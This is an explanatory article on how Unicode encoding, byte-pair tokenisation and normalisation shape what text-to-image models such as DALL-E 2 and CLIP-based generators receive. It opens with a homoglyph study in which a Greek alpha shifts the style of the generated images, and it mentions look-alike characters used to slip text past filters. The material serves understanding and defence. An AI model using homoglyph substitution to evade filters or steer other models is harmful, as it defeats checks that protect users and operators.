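# How tokenisation and character encoding cause unexpected behaviour in multimodal models trained on web data

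## Characters, bytes, tokens and text encoders

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 turns the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" into pictures of cities in various architectural styles. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues replaced the Latin capital A in that prompt with the Greek capital alpha, which looks the same on screen, and the pictures showed cities in a traditional Greek style (*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, 2022).

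Two sentences can look identical to a human reader but be stored differently, because computers store text as numbers and letters that look alike can have different numbers. A character encoding is the set of rules that assigns numbers to characters and turns those numbers into stored data. A tokeniser then splits the stored text into tokens, the units that a neural network takes as input. A multimodal model, which handles text together with images or speech, processes these tokens rather than the shapes of the letters, so two strings that look alike can be different inputs with different learned associations. Developers train most such models on text and images from the public web, where a few scripts are abundant and many others are scarce. This imbalance causes much of the odd behaviour.

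### Characters, glyphs and code points

Modern software stores text according to Unicode, a standard that the Unicode Consortium maintains. Unicode distinguishes characters from glyphs. *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its design, describes a character as an abstract unit, the smallest part of written language that has its own meaning. A glyph is a shape that a font draws for a character. The lowercase Cyrillic letter п usually has different italic shapes in Russia and Serbia, but it is a single character. The standard covers only characters and leaves glyphs to font makers.

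Each character has a code point, a whole number usually written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, with A to F standing for ten to fifteen). Code points run from 0 to 10FFFF, so there are 1,114,112 in total. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, put the number in use at roughly 150,000.

A script is a set of characters that people use together to write one or more languages, such as Latin for English and Vietnamese, or Cyrillic for Russian and Serbian. Unicode gives each letter in a script one code point, whatever the language, so the French *i grec* and the German *ypsilon* are both U+0059, the letter Y. Letters from different scripts get separate code points even if they look identical. The Unicode Consortium gives the small o as an example. Latin o, Cyrillic o and Greek omicron look almost the same in most fonts, but they come from three scripts, and many older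 encodings already treated them as different characters. If the three shared a code point, converting between those encodings and Unicode would lose information.

Separate code points for capitals that look the same also allow software to convert text to lower case correctly. Unicode contains three characters that look like a capital D with a bar through it, each with a different small form. If they shared one code point, software would have no way to pick the right small letter. Capital A has the same problem, since its small form is a in Latin and α in Greek.

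Homoglyphs are characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different code points. For example, the Latin letter U+0041, the Greek letter U+0391 and the Cyrillic letter U+0410 all look like a capital A.

### From code points to bytes

Computers store and send data in bytes. A byte is a group of eight bits, each 0 or 1, and two hexadecimal digits are enough to write it down. The usual way to turn code points into bytes is UTF-8, which 98.5% of all websites used in 2025 according to the survey that Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, cite. UTF-8 spends one byte on the lowest code points and up to four on the highest. The chapter of the standard in which the Unicode Consortium defines the encoding sets out these patterns, where each x stands for one bit of the code point:

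| Code points | Bit pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx | Latin M (U+004D): 4D |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | Cyrillic small а (U+0430): D0 B0 |
| U+0800 to U+FFFF | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | Chinese 二 (U+4E8C): E4 BA 8C |
| U+10000 to U+10FFFF | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | an Old Italic letter (U+10302): F0 90 8C 82 |

The three capital letters show how this works. Latin A is 41 in hexadecimal, or 1000001 in binary. Its seven bits fit the one-byte pattern, which gives the byte 01000001, still 41 in hexadecimal. Greek alpha is 391 in hexadecimal, which needs more than seven bits, so the encoder uses the two-byte pattern. It writes the number with eleven bits, 01110010001, then puts the first five (01110) after the prefix 110 and the last six (010001) after the prefix 10. The two bytes are 11001110 and 10010001, or CE 91. Cyrillic A is 410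 in hexadecimal, or 10000010000 in binary. The same steps split it into 10000 and 010000 and yield D0 90.

The Latin capital A, Greek capital alpha and Cyrillic capital A look the same to a reader, but their UTF-8 encodings, 41, CE 91 and D0 90, have no byte in common, so the resemblance is lost. The first byte does give some indication of the script. Under the UTF-8 bit pattern, every character whose first byte is D0 lies between U+0400 and U+043F, a range that contains only Cyrillic, and every character whose first byte is CE lies in the Greek block. The link is looser for scripts with higher code points. Land and Arnett point out that the same opening bytes can begin characters of different scripts.

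The length of a text in bytes also depends on its script. In Land and Arnett's measurements, English averages 1.01 bytes per character, Russian 1.81, Hindi 2.51 and Japanese 2.74. Russian letters take two bytes each and Hindi letters take three, but the averages are a little lower, presumably because spaces, digits and common punctuation take one byte in any language.

### Byte-pair encoding

A model could work on bytes directly, but its inputs would be long. It could have one vocabulary entry per character, but it would need thousands of entries for reasonable coverage, as Firestone and colleagues note. Most current tokenisers instead use byte-pair encoding (BPE). According to a University of Washington lecture, BPE is the universal method for learning tokeniser vocabularies today.

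BPE began as a way to compress files. In 1994 Gage proposed replacing the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file with a single byte that the file did not use, and then repeating the step. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method to split words into pieces, starting from characters. In 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 introduced the byte-level version, which starts from the 256 possible bytes (Shravan, 2026, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*). Since any text in UTF-8 is a series of bytes, a byte-level tokeniser can represent any text.

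The algorithm has two phases, one in which it builds a vocabulary from a corpus and one in which it applies that vocabulary to new text. A toy corpus of twenty words is enough to follow it:

- the English word "at", eight times
- the English word "cat", five times
- the Russian word "А" (Cyrillic, meaning "and" or "but"), six times
- the Greek letter "Α" standing alone, once

The vocabulary starts with the 256 single bytes. Each word is a sequence of bytes. "cat" has three, the Cyrillic letter is D0 90 and the Greek letter is CE 91. The algorithm counts how often each pair of adjacent bytes occurs within words. The most frequent pair is a + t, which occurs thirteen times, eight in "at" and five in "cat". The algorithm therefore adds "at" to the vocabulary as a new token and replaces every a + t in the corpus with it. It then counts the pairs again.

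| Adjacent pair | Count at the start | After merging a + t | After merging D0 + 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + t | 13 | – | – |
| D0 + 90 (Cyrillic A) | 6 | 6 | – |
| c + a | 5 | – | – |
| c + at | – | 5 | 5 |
| CE + 91 (Greek alpha) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second merge joins D0 and 90, making Cyrillic A a single token. The third joins c and "at" into "cat". If the designer has asked for three merges, the process ends here, with a vocabulary of 256 + 3 = 259 tokens. Greek alpha occurred only once, so its two bytes were never the most frequent pair and remain separate tokens. In the basic algorithm, the designer chooses only the number of merges. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: 50,000 merges, 256 single bytes and one end-of-text marker.

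To tokenise new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. With the toy vocabulary, "cat" becomes one token, and "hat", which is not in the corpus, becomes two, "h" and "at". Cyrillic A takes one token, while Greek alpha takes two.

The result is worse if a foreign letter is inside a word. If someone writes "cat" with the Cyrillic small а, whose bytes are D0 B0, the toy tokeniser can't merge a and t because there is no Latin a, so it can't merge c and "at" either. It outputs four tokens, c, D0, B0 and t, instead of the single token "cat". Replacing one letter has also changed how its neighbours are encoded, and a model can no longer use what it has learned about the token "cat".

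Two examples from Firestone and colleagues show both outcomes in vocabularies that are in use. The tokeniser of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, splits the Serbian words "Град градила" ("The city was built") into five tokens. The words take 23 bytes in UTF-8, so merges have joined most of the bytes into multi-byte tokens. One of these is the three-letter piece "рад", which occurs in both words. In contrast, cl100k_base, an OpenAI vocabulary, splits the opening word of the *Rigveda*, which has nine code points in the Devanagari script, into twelve tokens. The first token consists of the bytes E0 A4, which form the letter अ only when combined with the next token.

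Another token in the same word holds a complete vowel-cancelling sign and the first two bytes of the next letter. Ordinary byte-level BPE permits this because it counts pairs of bytes and has no rule about where a character ends. Land and Arnett found 874 tokens that mix whole and partial characters in the vocabulary of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

With enough training text in a script, merges can remove nearly all of the disadvantage it has from needing more bytes per character in UTF-8. Land and Arnett trained a tokeniser with 256,000 merges on a multilingual sample of web text. Russian averages 1.81 bytes per character and English 1.01, but after the merges Russian needed about 0.23 tokens per character and English 0.22. The result depends on how often a script occurs in the tokeniser's training text, and the algorithm cannot compensate if the designers include too little of it.

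### From tokens to embeddings

A token is an entry in a list, identified by its position. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, *instant_clip_tokenizer*, a program that reproduces the tokeniser of CLIP (described below), turns "Hi there" into the numbers 49406, 1883, 997 and 49407. The first and last numbers mark the start and end of the text. The sizes of the numbers have no meaning. The fast.ai tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that each number is a key to a table. The program looks up the row with that number, which holds a list of values that training adjusts. This list is the token's embedding.

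Before training, the rows for Latin a and Greek α are as unrelated as any two others in the table. Any similarity or meaningful difference they later have comes from training. Training makes few adjustments to a row whose token is rare in the training text, whatever the token's script.

A text encoder takes the rows for all the tokens in a text and computes an embedding, or a series of embeddings, for the whole text. Most text encoders are transformers, neural networks that update the values for each token step by step, using the other tokens. The most important text encoder in the history of image generation is CLIP's. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it together with an image encoder so that a picture and its caption would receive similar embeddings.

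The base-size text encoder is a twelve-layer transformer with about 63 million parameters. It uses a BPE vocabulary of 49,152 entries on lower-cased text. Lower-casing does not convert Greek or Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. The Greek capital alpha becomes α (U+03B1, bytes CE B1), which a reader could now tell from a Latin a, but the Cyrillic capital А becomes the Cyrillic а, which looks the same as the Latin letter. Two markers enclose the text, and the last layer's output at the end marker serves as the embedding of the whole text. Radford and colleagues capped the sequence at 76 tokens to save computation. OpenAI's released code, which Hugging Face's *CLIP tokenizer* copies, sets the limit at 77, including the two markers.

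### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford and colleagues gathered the training data, 400 million images paired with their accompanying text, from public sources on the internet. They selected pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from the words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

No person told the encoders what any word means. Training set them a matching task instead. The procedure takes a batch of N pairs, computes an embedding for each image and each text, and compares every image with every text. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers u and v:

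cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A batch of N images and their N captions gives N × N combinations, of which N are true pairs and the other N² − N are false. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption among 32,768.

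If s(i, k) is the similarity of image i and text k, the procedure converts the similarities for image i into shares that add up to one. The share of the right caption is

p(i) = exp(s(i, i)/τ) / [exp(s(i, 1)/τ) + … + exp(s(i, N)/τ)]

and the penalty is −log p(i), which is near zero when the right caption has nearly the whole share. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and the loss is the average of both. The value τ controls how sharply small differences in similarity count. It started at 0.07 and was itself adjustable. To take a small case, let an image have a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and of 0.2 and 0.1 with two wrong ones. At τ = 0.07 the right caption has a share of about 77% and the penalty is 0.26. Training then nudges the values in both encoders, including the rows of the tokens in these captions, so that the share would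 be higher next time.

This objective trains the text encoder to use any feature of a caption that helps identify its image, whether or not a human would call that feature part of the meaning. If captions with Greek letters tend to accompany pictures of Greek places, then a Greek letter is evidence about the picture, regardless of the word it occurs in. The objective does not train the encoder to treat Latin A and Greek alpha as the same letter because the encoder's input does not include how they look on screen.

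### How an image generator uses the embeddings

Language-conditioned models, such as DALL-E 2, use text to steer their output. Struppek and colleagues describe three stages in DALL-E 2. First, CLIP's text encoder computes an embedding of the prompt. A second network, the prior, then uses this to produce an image embedding, which estimates what CLIP's image encoder would compute for a picture that fits the prompt. Finally, a decoder generates a picture from the image embedding.

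Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, uses the output of a text encoder directly to guide the drawing, without the image embedding. In version 1.5, the encoder is CLIP's. Both systems draw with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, with the embeddings influencing each step.

This division of labour matters for finding faults because the image generator has no access to the letters of the prompt. It cannot detect that an A is Greek or that a word contains a letter from another alphabet. If the encoder places the prompt in a different region of its embedding space, the generator draws what belongs there, and the result may be a good picture, as it was with the Greek city.

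### Three kinds of failure

An unusual character can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different repairs. They are lost meaning, shifted meaning and excessive length.

Lost meaning occurs when the content of a character or word does not reach the model. Older tokenisers with a fixed list of words or characters replace anything not on the list with a single placeholder, the unknown token. In an example from the University of Washington lecture, a tokeniser without an entry for "Milky" replaces that word with the placeholder in a sentence about the Milky Way, and no later stage can recover it. A byte-level tokeniser never needs the placeholder, but it can still cause a milder loss, because bytes that seldom occurred together in training reach the model intact but correspond to nothing it has learned. The typical sign is an output that ignores the character or responds to it inconsistently.

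When a character's meaning shifts, the model processes the character but also adds an association from its script. Given the city prompt with a Greek alpha, DALL-E 2 still drew a sunlit city, but with Greek features. Struppek and colleagues trace the effect to the text encoder. The association it has learned is in a sense correct, since Greek letters and Greek subjects do appear together on the web, but it produces the wrong result when the letter replaces an English article. The sign of this failure is a recognisable change in the output that fits the character's script.

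The two effects can occur together. A foreign letter inside the word "city" could break the word into unfamiliar pieces, as happened to "cat" above, and also pull the picture towards the letter's culture. Struppek and colleagues therefore placed most of their foreign letters in articles and prepositions, where losing the word barely affects the picture and any change of style is easier to attribute to the script.

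Excessive length occurs when the tokeniser represents the text faithfully but uses so many tokens that part of it no longer fits. Shravan's example is a 37-character sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script. His tokeniser splits it into 21 tokens. The tokeniser shared by the language models Mistral-Nemo and Sarvam-m has a vocabulary of the same size but uses 99 tokens, because it has no tokens for Odia letters and encodes each one as three bytes. The ratio was similar over 60.3 million words of Odia text, for which the second tokeniser used 4.31 times as many tokens as Shravan's.

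Both belong to language models that accept far longer inputs, where the extra tokens mainly add computing time. A sentence of 99 tokens would not fit in a text encoder with CLIP's limit. The software would have to reject it or cut off the end, and a user who had put the most important detail last would get a picture without it. Adding a vocabulary entry for each Odia letter would largely fix this. It would not prevent the Greek city, because a letter can have its own token and still carry the associations of its script.

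## Characters that look alike, and what normalisation can repair

The Greek alpha changed DALL-E 2's pictures because no program had converted it to a Latin A before the prompt was tokenised. Software does convert many other characters in this way, and the standard method is normalisation, which replaces certain different encodings of the same character with a single one. Normalisation would not have changed the alpha, because it removes only some of the differences between texts that look the same.

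### Equal-looking text in ordinary writing

People often type homoglyphs without meaning to. Persian uses the Arabic script, and both languages have a letter yeh, but Unicode gives the Persian letter the code point U+06CC and the Arabic one U+064A. The two look the same except at the end of a word, where only the Arabic letter has two dots below it. Anyone who writes Persian on an Arabic keyboard types U+064A, usually without noticing.

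Chechen, Avar and several other languages of the Caucasus use the Cyrillic script with an extra letter, the palochka (U+04C0), a vertical stroke that looks like a Latin capital I. Standard Russian keyboards have no key for it, so people commonly type a Latin I or the digit 1 instead. The Chechen word хӀун ("what") therefore has several spellings that readers accept as the same word. In UTF-8 its second character is D3 80 for the palochka, 49 for a Latin I and 31 for the digit, so a tokeniser receives three different strings.

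Unicode also allows more than one encoding of a single character. The letter é can be one code point, U+00E9 (bytes C3 A9), or the letter e followed by a combining acute accent, U+0301 (bytes 65 CC 81 in total). They look identical when displayed. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (Gorman and Pinter, 2024) showed that even professionally made text collections mix such encodings. The Hindi Dependency Treebank, a set of grammatically annotated sentences, contains the word for "flood" in two forms, one with a single code point for its last letter and one with a plain letter and a separate dot. Two Arabic collections contain the same word with its vowel mark and doubling mark in opposite orders.

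Unicode also has separate characters for some variants of ordinary letters and digits, often because older encodings did. Japanese text uses full-width Latin letters, which fill the same square as a Japanese character. Text copied from typeset documents can contain ﬁ as one character (U+FB01) instead of f and i. Other variants include superscript digits, circled numbers and whole alphabets of mathematical letters, which some people use to style posts online. A careful reader can see most of these differences but still reads the same words.

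Some characters have no shape of their own, such as the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which keeps the letters on either side of it from connecting. Persian spelling needs it. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a Persian sequence of six letters means "names of", but with a non-joiner after the fourth letter it means "a letter". A reader can tell the two apart because the fourth letter changes shape. After a letter that never connects to the next one, a stray non-joiner makes no visible difference. Malayalam also needs the non-joiner in its word for "eyewitness", while the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs the zero-width joiner (U+200D), which has the opposite effect.

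Finally, a program can decode correct bytes with the wrong encoding. If it reads the UTF-8 bytes of é, C3 A9, as Latin-1, an older encoding with one byte per character, it gets Ã©. This damage is visible, but only in the copy, since the original page still looks right. Such copies also end up in web captions. Sometimes even the correct reading is in doubt, as with the byte 5C in the Japanese encoding Shift-JIS, which some software reads as a backslash and other software as a yen sign, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026).

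### The four normalisation forms

*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Standard Annex 15) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two encodings of é, represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, linking characters that represent the same abstract character but may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as ² and 2.

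Unicode's four normalisation forms differ in which equivalence they use and whether they leave characters in pieces or put them back together. NFD and NFC use only canonical equivalence, while NFKD and NFKC also use compatibility equivalence. The D stands for decomposition, the final C for composition, and the K for compatibility, since C was already in use.

The normalisation algorithm first splits every character into its parts, repeating until none can be split further. It then sorts any run of combining marks into a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC also merge each letter with its marks wherever Unicode has a single character for the combination.

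For example, a text may contain a D with a dot above (Ḋ, one code point) followed by a combining dot below. The first step splits this into D, dot above, dot below. The second puts the lower dot first. In NFC, the third step merges D and the lower dot into Ḍ, and the upper dot stays separate because Unicode has no single character with both. Entering the dots in the other order would give the same code points after normalisation. The reordering also repairs the Arabic word with its two marks in different orders.

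| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | e + U+0301 | U+00E9 | e + U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| e + U+0301 | e + U+0301 | U+00E9 | e + U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| ångström sign (U+212B) | A + U+030A | Å (U+00C5) | A + U+030A | Å (U+00C5) |
| Hindi ढ़ (U+095D) | U+0922 + U+093C | U+0922 + U+093C | U+0922 + U+093C | U+0922 + U+093C |
| ﬁ (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | f + i | f + i |
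| full-width A (U+FF21) | unchanged | unchanged | A (U+0041) | A (U+0041) |
| x² | unchanged | unchanged | x2 | x2 |
| Cyrillic А (U+0410) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

NFC normally merges the pieces of a character, but the Hindi letter is an exception. The standard excludes a small set of characters, mostly from Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew, from merging, so the letter stays in two pieces in every form. For most purposes, consistency matters more than whether characters are merged or split, so Gorman and Pinter recommend any of the four forms as long as developers apply it everywhere.

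### What normalisation leaves alone, and what NFKC destroys

All four normalisation forms leave Cyrillic А unchanged. Normalisation uses a table of decompositions that links variants of the same abstract character, and Cyrillic А and Latin A are separate abstract characters, although they look alike. The ångström sign in the table above does become an ordinary letter, and the ohm sign becomes the Greek capital omega, because Unicode had encoded each of these letters twice to stay compatible with older standards.

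Mapping Cyrillic letters to Latin ones would also break lower-casing, which relies on their separate code points. The Unicode Consortium cannot add such a mapping now, because its stability policy guarantees that existing characters will normalise the same way in every future version.

The same limit applies to most of the everyday errors above. No normalisation form merges Persian and Arabic yeh, turns a digit 1 into a palochka, or removes a stray non-joiner. The damaged text Ã© consists of two legitimate Latin-1 characters, and NFC never alters text made up only of those. Some letters that seem to carry a mark also have no decomposition. Gorman and Pinter point to the Polish ł and the Scandinavian ø, which do not split into a base letter and a stroke.

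NFKC and NFKD repair more than the canonical forms do, but they discard distinctions that can carry meaning. They turn 20 m² into 20 m2, and x² into x2, which no longer indicates to a speech synthesiser that it should be read as "x squared". The fraction ¼ becomes a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so 2¼ turns into 21⁄4. The Unicode Consortium warns that these two forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting everything to capitals, which is useful for matching but is not always an appropriate change to the text.

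Some tokeniser designers accept this loss. SentencePiece, a widely used program for building tokenisers, applies NFKC by default, though developers can choose otherwise or supply their own replacement rules (*SentencePiece*, 2018). Many model makers do not normalise at all. Of the fourteen tokenisers listed in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), ten apply no normalisation form, including those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Two use NFC, one uses NFD and one uses NFKC. A vocabulary built without normalisation can hold two separate tokens for é, and a model then has to learn the meaning of each from only some of the examples.

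### How much normalisation changes results

Altıntaş and colleagues used the same fourteen tokenisers for a controlled comparison. They trained fourteen language models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, token budget and mix of languages, and with the same starting values wherever vocabularies overlapped. They then asked simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, first in standard spelling and then with altered text. Their measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

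(accuracy on standard text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on standard text

A drop of 0.53 means that a model with 90% right answers on the standard text falls to about 42%.

| Change to the text | Average of 14 models | XGLM (NFKC) | Aya (NFC) | GPT-2 (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in styled Unicode characters | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| English with homoglyphs | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
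| Persian with zero-width characters | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Persian typed on an Arabic keyboard | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The column names refer to the tokenisers, since Altıntaş and colleagues trained all the models themselves. Styled characters cause the largest losses, and NFKC removes most of those losses. It converts styled letters to plain ones before tokenisation, which is the obvious explanation for XGLM's smaller drop. XGLM's tokeniser also differs from the others in its algorithm and vocabulary, but no other model had a drop below 0.51. However, a model with this tokeniser can't write styled characters faithfully.

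Normalisation does not explain the other rows. XGLM did well on homoglyphs, with a drop of 0.03, but Phi-3 had the same drop and its tokeniser applies no normalisation form. With only 40 basic questions in each language, differences of a few hundredths mean little. The Arabic keyboard lowered every model's performance, including the three whose tokenisers use NFC or NFKC. That result reflects more than yeh, because an Arabic keyboard also lacks four other Persian letters. Invisible characters did no harm on average in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that they do harm in Persian because it relies on both spaces and joining rules to separate words.

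Increasing model size helped only a little. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, and the average drop across all their tests was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at one billion and 0.22 at seven billion.

Canonical repairs have smaller effects because they concern fewer words. Gorman and Pinter trained a program that analyses Hindi grammar on the treebank containing both spellings of "flood", once with the original text and once after NFKC. The share of words that the program attached correctly, with the right grammatical label, rose from 87.09% to 87.38%. This removes about one error in 44 for almost no extra work. They attribute the gain to NFKC composing the letter and its dot into one character. The standard's exclusion rule actually keeps the two separate, but the explanation still holds because NFKC makes the two spellings identical.

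Two other studies also found small effects. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) reports that normalising the scripts of Indian languages lowered the average number of tokens per word by about 2%, from 1.695 to 1.663. The normalisation included rules specific to each script, so this figure does not isolate the effect of any one Unicode form. In *Standardizing linguistic data* (2020), a study of older French, NFKD helped on a small corpus, but on a larger one it reduced accuracy in finding the dictionary form of words from 98.62% to 98.48%. Normalisation presumably helps less when a model has more examples to learn from.

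The choice between NFC and NFD could matter more for input length. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares the two for the Ethiopic and Arabic scripts, on the grounds that the wrong form might double the token count of text with many marks. Those scripts are unlikely to show the largest effect, because Ethiopic syllables have no decompositions and only a handful of Arabic letters do. Korean is a clearer case. The syllable 한 takes three bytes in NFC, but NFD splits it into three letters of three bytes each. A tokeniser that learned its merges from NFC text would have few tokens for the separated letters, so a Korean prompt in NFD could exceed a short limit such as CLIP's.

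All of these measurements come from text-only systems. A multimodal model's text encoder begins with the same steps, so similar losses are likely, but their effect on images or speech may be larger or smaller.

### Comparing texts by their skeletons

People also use look-alike characters deliberately, to imitate names or to get text past filters. Detecting them requires comparing characters by shape. Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, does this mainly with a table that maps characters that look the same to a common prototype. Cyrillic с maps to Latin c, Greek capital alpha to Latin A, and the ligature œ to the letters o and e. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

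To compare two strings, a program computes the skeleton of each one:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible, such as the joiners.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

For right-to-left scripts, it first arranges the characters in display order. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. "A city in bright sunshine" has the same skeleton with a Latin A as with a Greek alpha, so this test detects the substitution, which normalisation does not. It also matches the three spellings of хӀун, because the palochka, the Latin I and the digit 1 all have lowercase l as their prototype.

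The Unicode Consortium rules out giving a model the skeleton instead of the original text, and a few examples show why. The digit 1 maps to l, so a prompt for "11 cats" would become "ll cats". Deleting the joiners would make the Persian for "a letter" identical to the Persian for "names of". The table also treats the Turkish letters ı and i as equal because they look the same under an accent, so *ılık* ("lukewarm") and *ilik* ("marrow") would merge. The long s of old printing, ſ, becomes s under NFKC but f in a skeleton, because it looks like f. This is one of the 31 disagreements that paultendo counts. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, which would be awkward for a model trained on skeletons from an earlier version.

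The comparison also needs an original. A website can compare a new username with existing ones, but an image generator has no original to compare a prompt with. Its developer could compare each word with a dictionary, which would correct "cаt" with a Cyrillic а but would also turn the Russian word сор ("litter") into the English "cop", because the two have the same skeleton. The table also has gaps. On some common systems, the Tamil word *shri* looks identical with either of two different first letters. Those letters look different in other contexts, so a table of single characters cannot link them.

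### Filtering and replacing characters at the input

A developer who doesn't retrain the text encoder against homoglyphs has to act on the prompt itself. The mildest measure is to detect mixed scripts, using the test in Unicode Technical Standard 39, and warn the user. A program looks up the scripts in which people use each character, and the string is mixed if its characters have no script in common. Digits and punctuation count as belonging to every script, and special rules allow the usual combinations of scripts in Japanese and Korean.

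Applied word by word, this test finds the Cyrillic letter in "cаt" but misses the Greek alpha in the city prompt, because the alpha stands alone as the article and so forms an entirely Greek word. Applied to the whole prompt, the test finds the alpha, but it also flags every English prompt that contains a name in Greek or Russian. It flags хӀун if the writer used a Latin I but accepts it if the writer used a digit. It cannot detect an Arabic yeh in a Persian word, because the Arabic and Persian forms of the letter belong to the same script. It also flags correct words such as "kΩ", for kilohm, which combines a Latin and a Greek letter.

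These false alarms matter less for identifiers such as usernames and domain names, for which the Unicode Consortium wrote the rules, because someone whose choice is refused can pick another name. Even for identifiers, the Consortium warns that the look-alike tests will flag many legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic. It also states explicitly in the standard that excluding characters from identifiers does not affect their use in ordinary text. A prompt is ordinary text, and people have good reasons to write names and places in their own script.

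Automatic replacement harms these users more than a warning would. Suppose a developer replaces every Cyrillic letter that has a Latin twin, to fix occasional typing errors in English. This also damages correct Russian. The name Сара ("Sara") consists entirely of such letters and becomes "Capa". In Москва ("Moscow"), four of the six letters change, which leaves a mix of scripts that matches no token for the Russian name.

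A more careful rule changes a letter only if the rest of its word belongs to another script. It repairs "cаt" and leaves Сара and Москва unchanged, but it still misses the lone alpha. For хIун with a Latin I, there are two possible replacements that look the same, the palochka and the Ukrainian letter І (U+0406), and choosing between them requires knowing the language. The same is true of yeh, because replacing U+064A with U+06CC is right for Persian but wrong for Arabic. Identifying the language is hard in a prompt of three or four words.

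Deleting marks and invisible characters is simpler, and developers often do it. It also shortens the input. In a comparison by Gorman and Pinter, the tokeniser of the language model LLaMA needed 62 tokens for an Arabic sentence with all its vowel marks and 28 without them. Deleting these marks changes little in most Arabic text, because writers normally omit them. Modern Greek writers do use accents, and without them νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county") become the same word. Deleting the joiners is also risky. Gorman and Pinter cite research on twelve South Asian languages which found that the language model mT5 covered Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala poorly. Its vocabulary lacked the joiners that these languages need, presumably because an earlier cleaning step had removed them from the training data.

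The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers allow a non-joiner only where it can change the appearance of the text, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. A filter built this way would keep the non-joiner in the Persian for "a letter" and delete most stray ones. For suspicious letters, the standard recommends refusing them but letting the user appeal. An image generator could similarly point out the Greek alpha, offer a Latin A, and let the user choose.

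## What tokenisers do with scripts they rarely saw

An image generator that accepts prompts as typed has to turn every character into tokens, including characters that have no token in its vocabulary. Such characters come up constantly in rare scripts, because Unicode has roughly 150,000 characters, while current vocabularies have about 30,000 to 260,000 entries, most of them for words and word pieces in common languages.

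### Three policies for a character without a token

The Amharic word ሰላም (*selam*, "peace", also a greeting) has three letters in the Ethiopic script, which UTF-8 encodes as E1 88 B0, E1 88 8B and E1 88 9D. If a vocabulary has no token for any of the three, the model's input depends on how the tokeniser's designers chose to handle missing characters.

Under the older policy, the tokeniser replaces each letter with an unknown token, so the model receives the same three tokens for every uncovered three-letter word. Image models have used this policy too. *VirTex* (2020) describes one that learned about images by writing captions for them, with a vocabulary of 10,000 entries that included an unknown token. *VirTex* uses BPE partly because it produces fewer unknown tokens than splitting captions at spaces. BPE that starts from characters can still produce unknown tokens, because merges only combine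 entries already in the vocabulary and cannot add a missing character.

Byte fallback avoids the placeholder by adding a token for each of the 256 bytes to a vocabulary of characters and longer pieces. The tokeniser uses the byte tokens only for characters it cannot represent otherwise. ሰላም becomes nine byte tokens, from which a program can rebuild the word exactly. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the tokenisers of the language models Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral have such byte tokens. Many of these tokens can never occur in practice. The letter M, for example, has its own character token, so the tokeniser never uses the byte token 4D.

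Byte-level BPE, used by GPT-2 and most later models, starts from bytes and merges them without regard to character boundaries. If it has no merges for Ethiopic, a three-letter Amharic word whose letters all begin with the bytes E1 88 becomes nine tokens, one per byte. A tokeniser whose training text included some Amharic may well have merged E1 88 into one token. The word then takes six tokens, but three of them are E1 88, which could begin any of 64 Ethiopic letters. With more Amharic text, further merges would give each letter, and eventually the whole word, its own token.

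| Policy | Tokens for ሰላም | Can a program rebuild the word? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | 3 placeholders | no | different words become identical |
| Characters with byte fallback | 9 single bytes | yes | length |
| Byte-level BPE, no merges for the script | 9 single bytes | yes | length |
| Byte-level BPE, one merge (E1 + 88) | 6, three of them fragments | yes | tokens that hold part of a letter |

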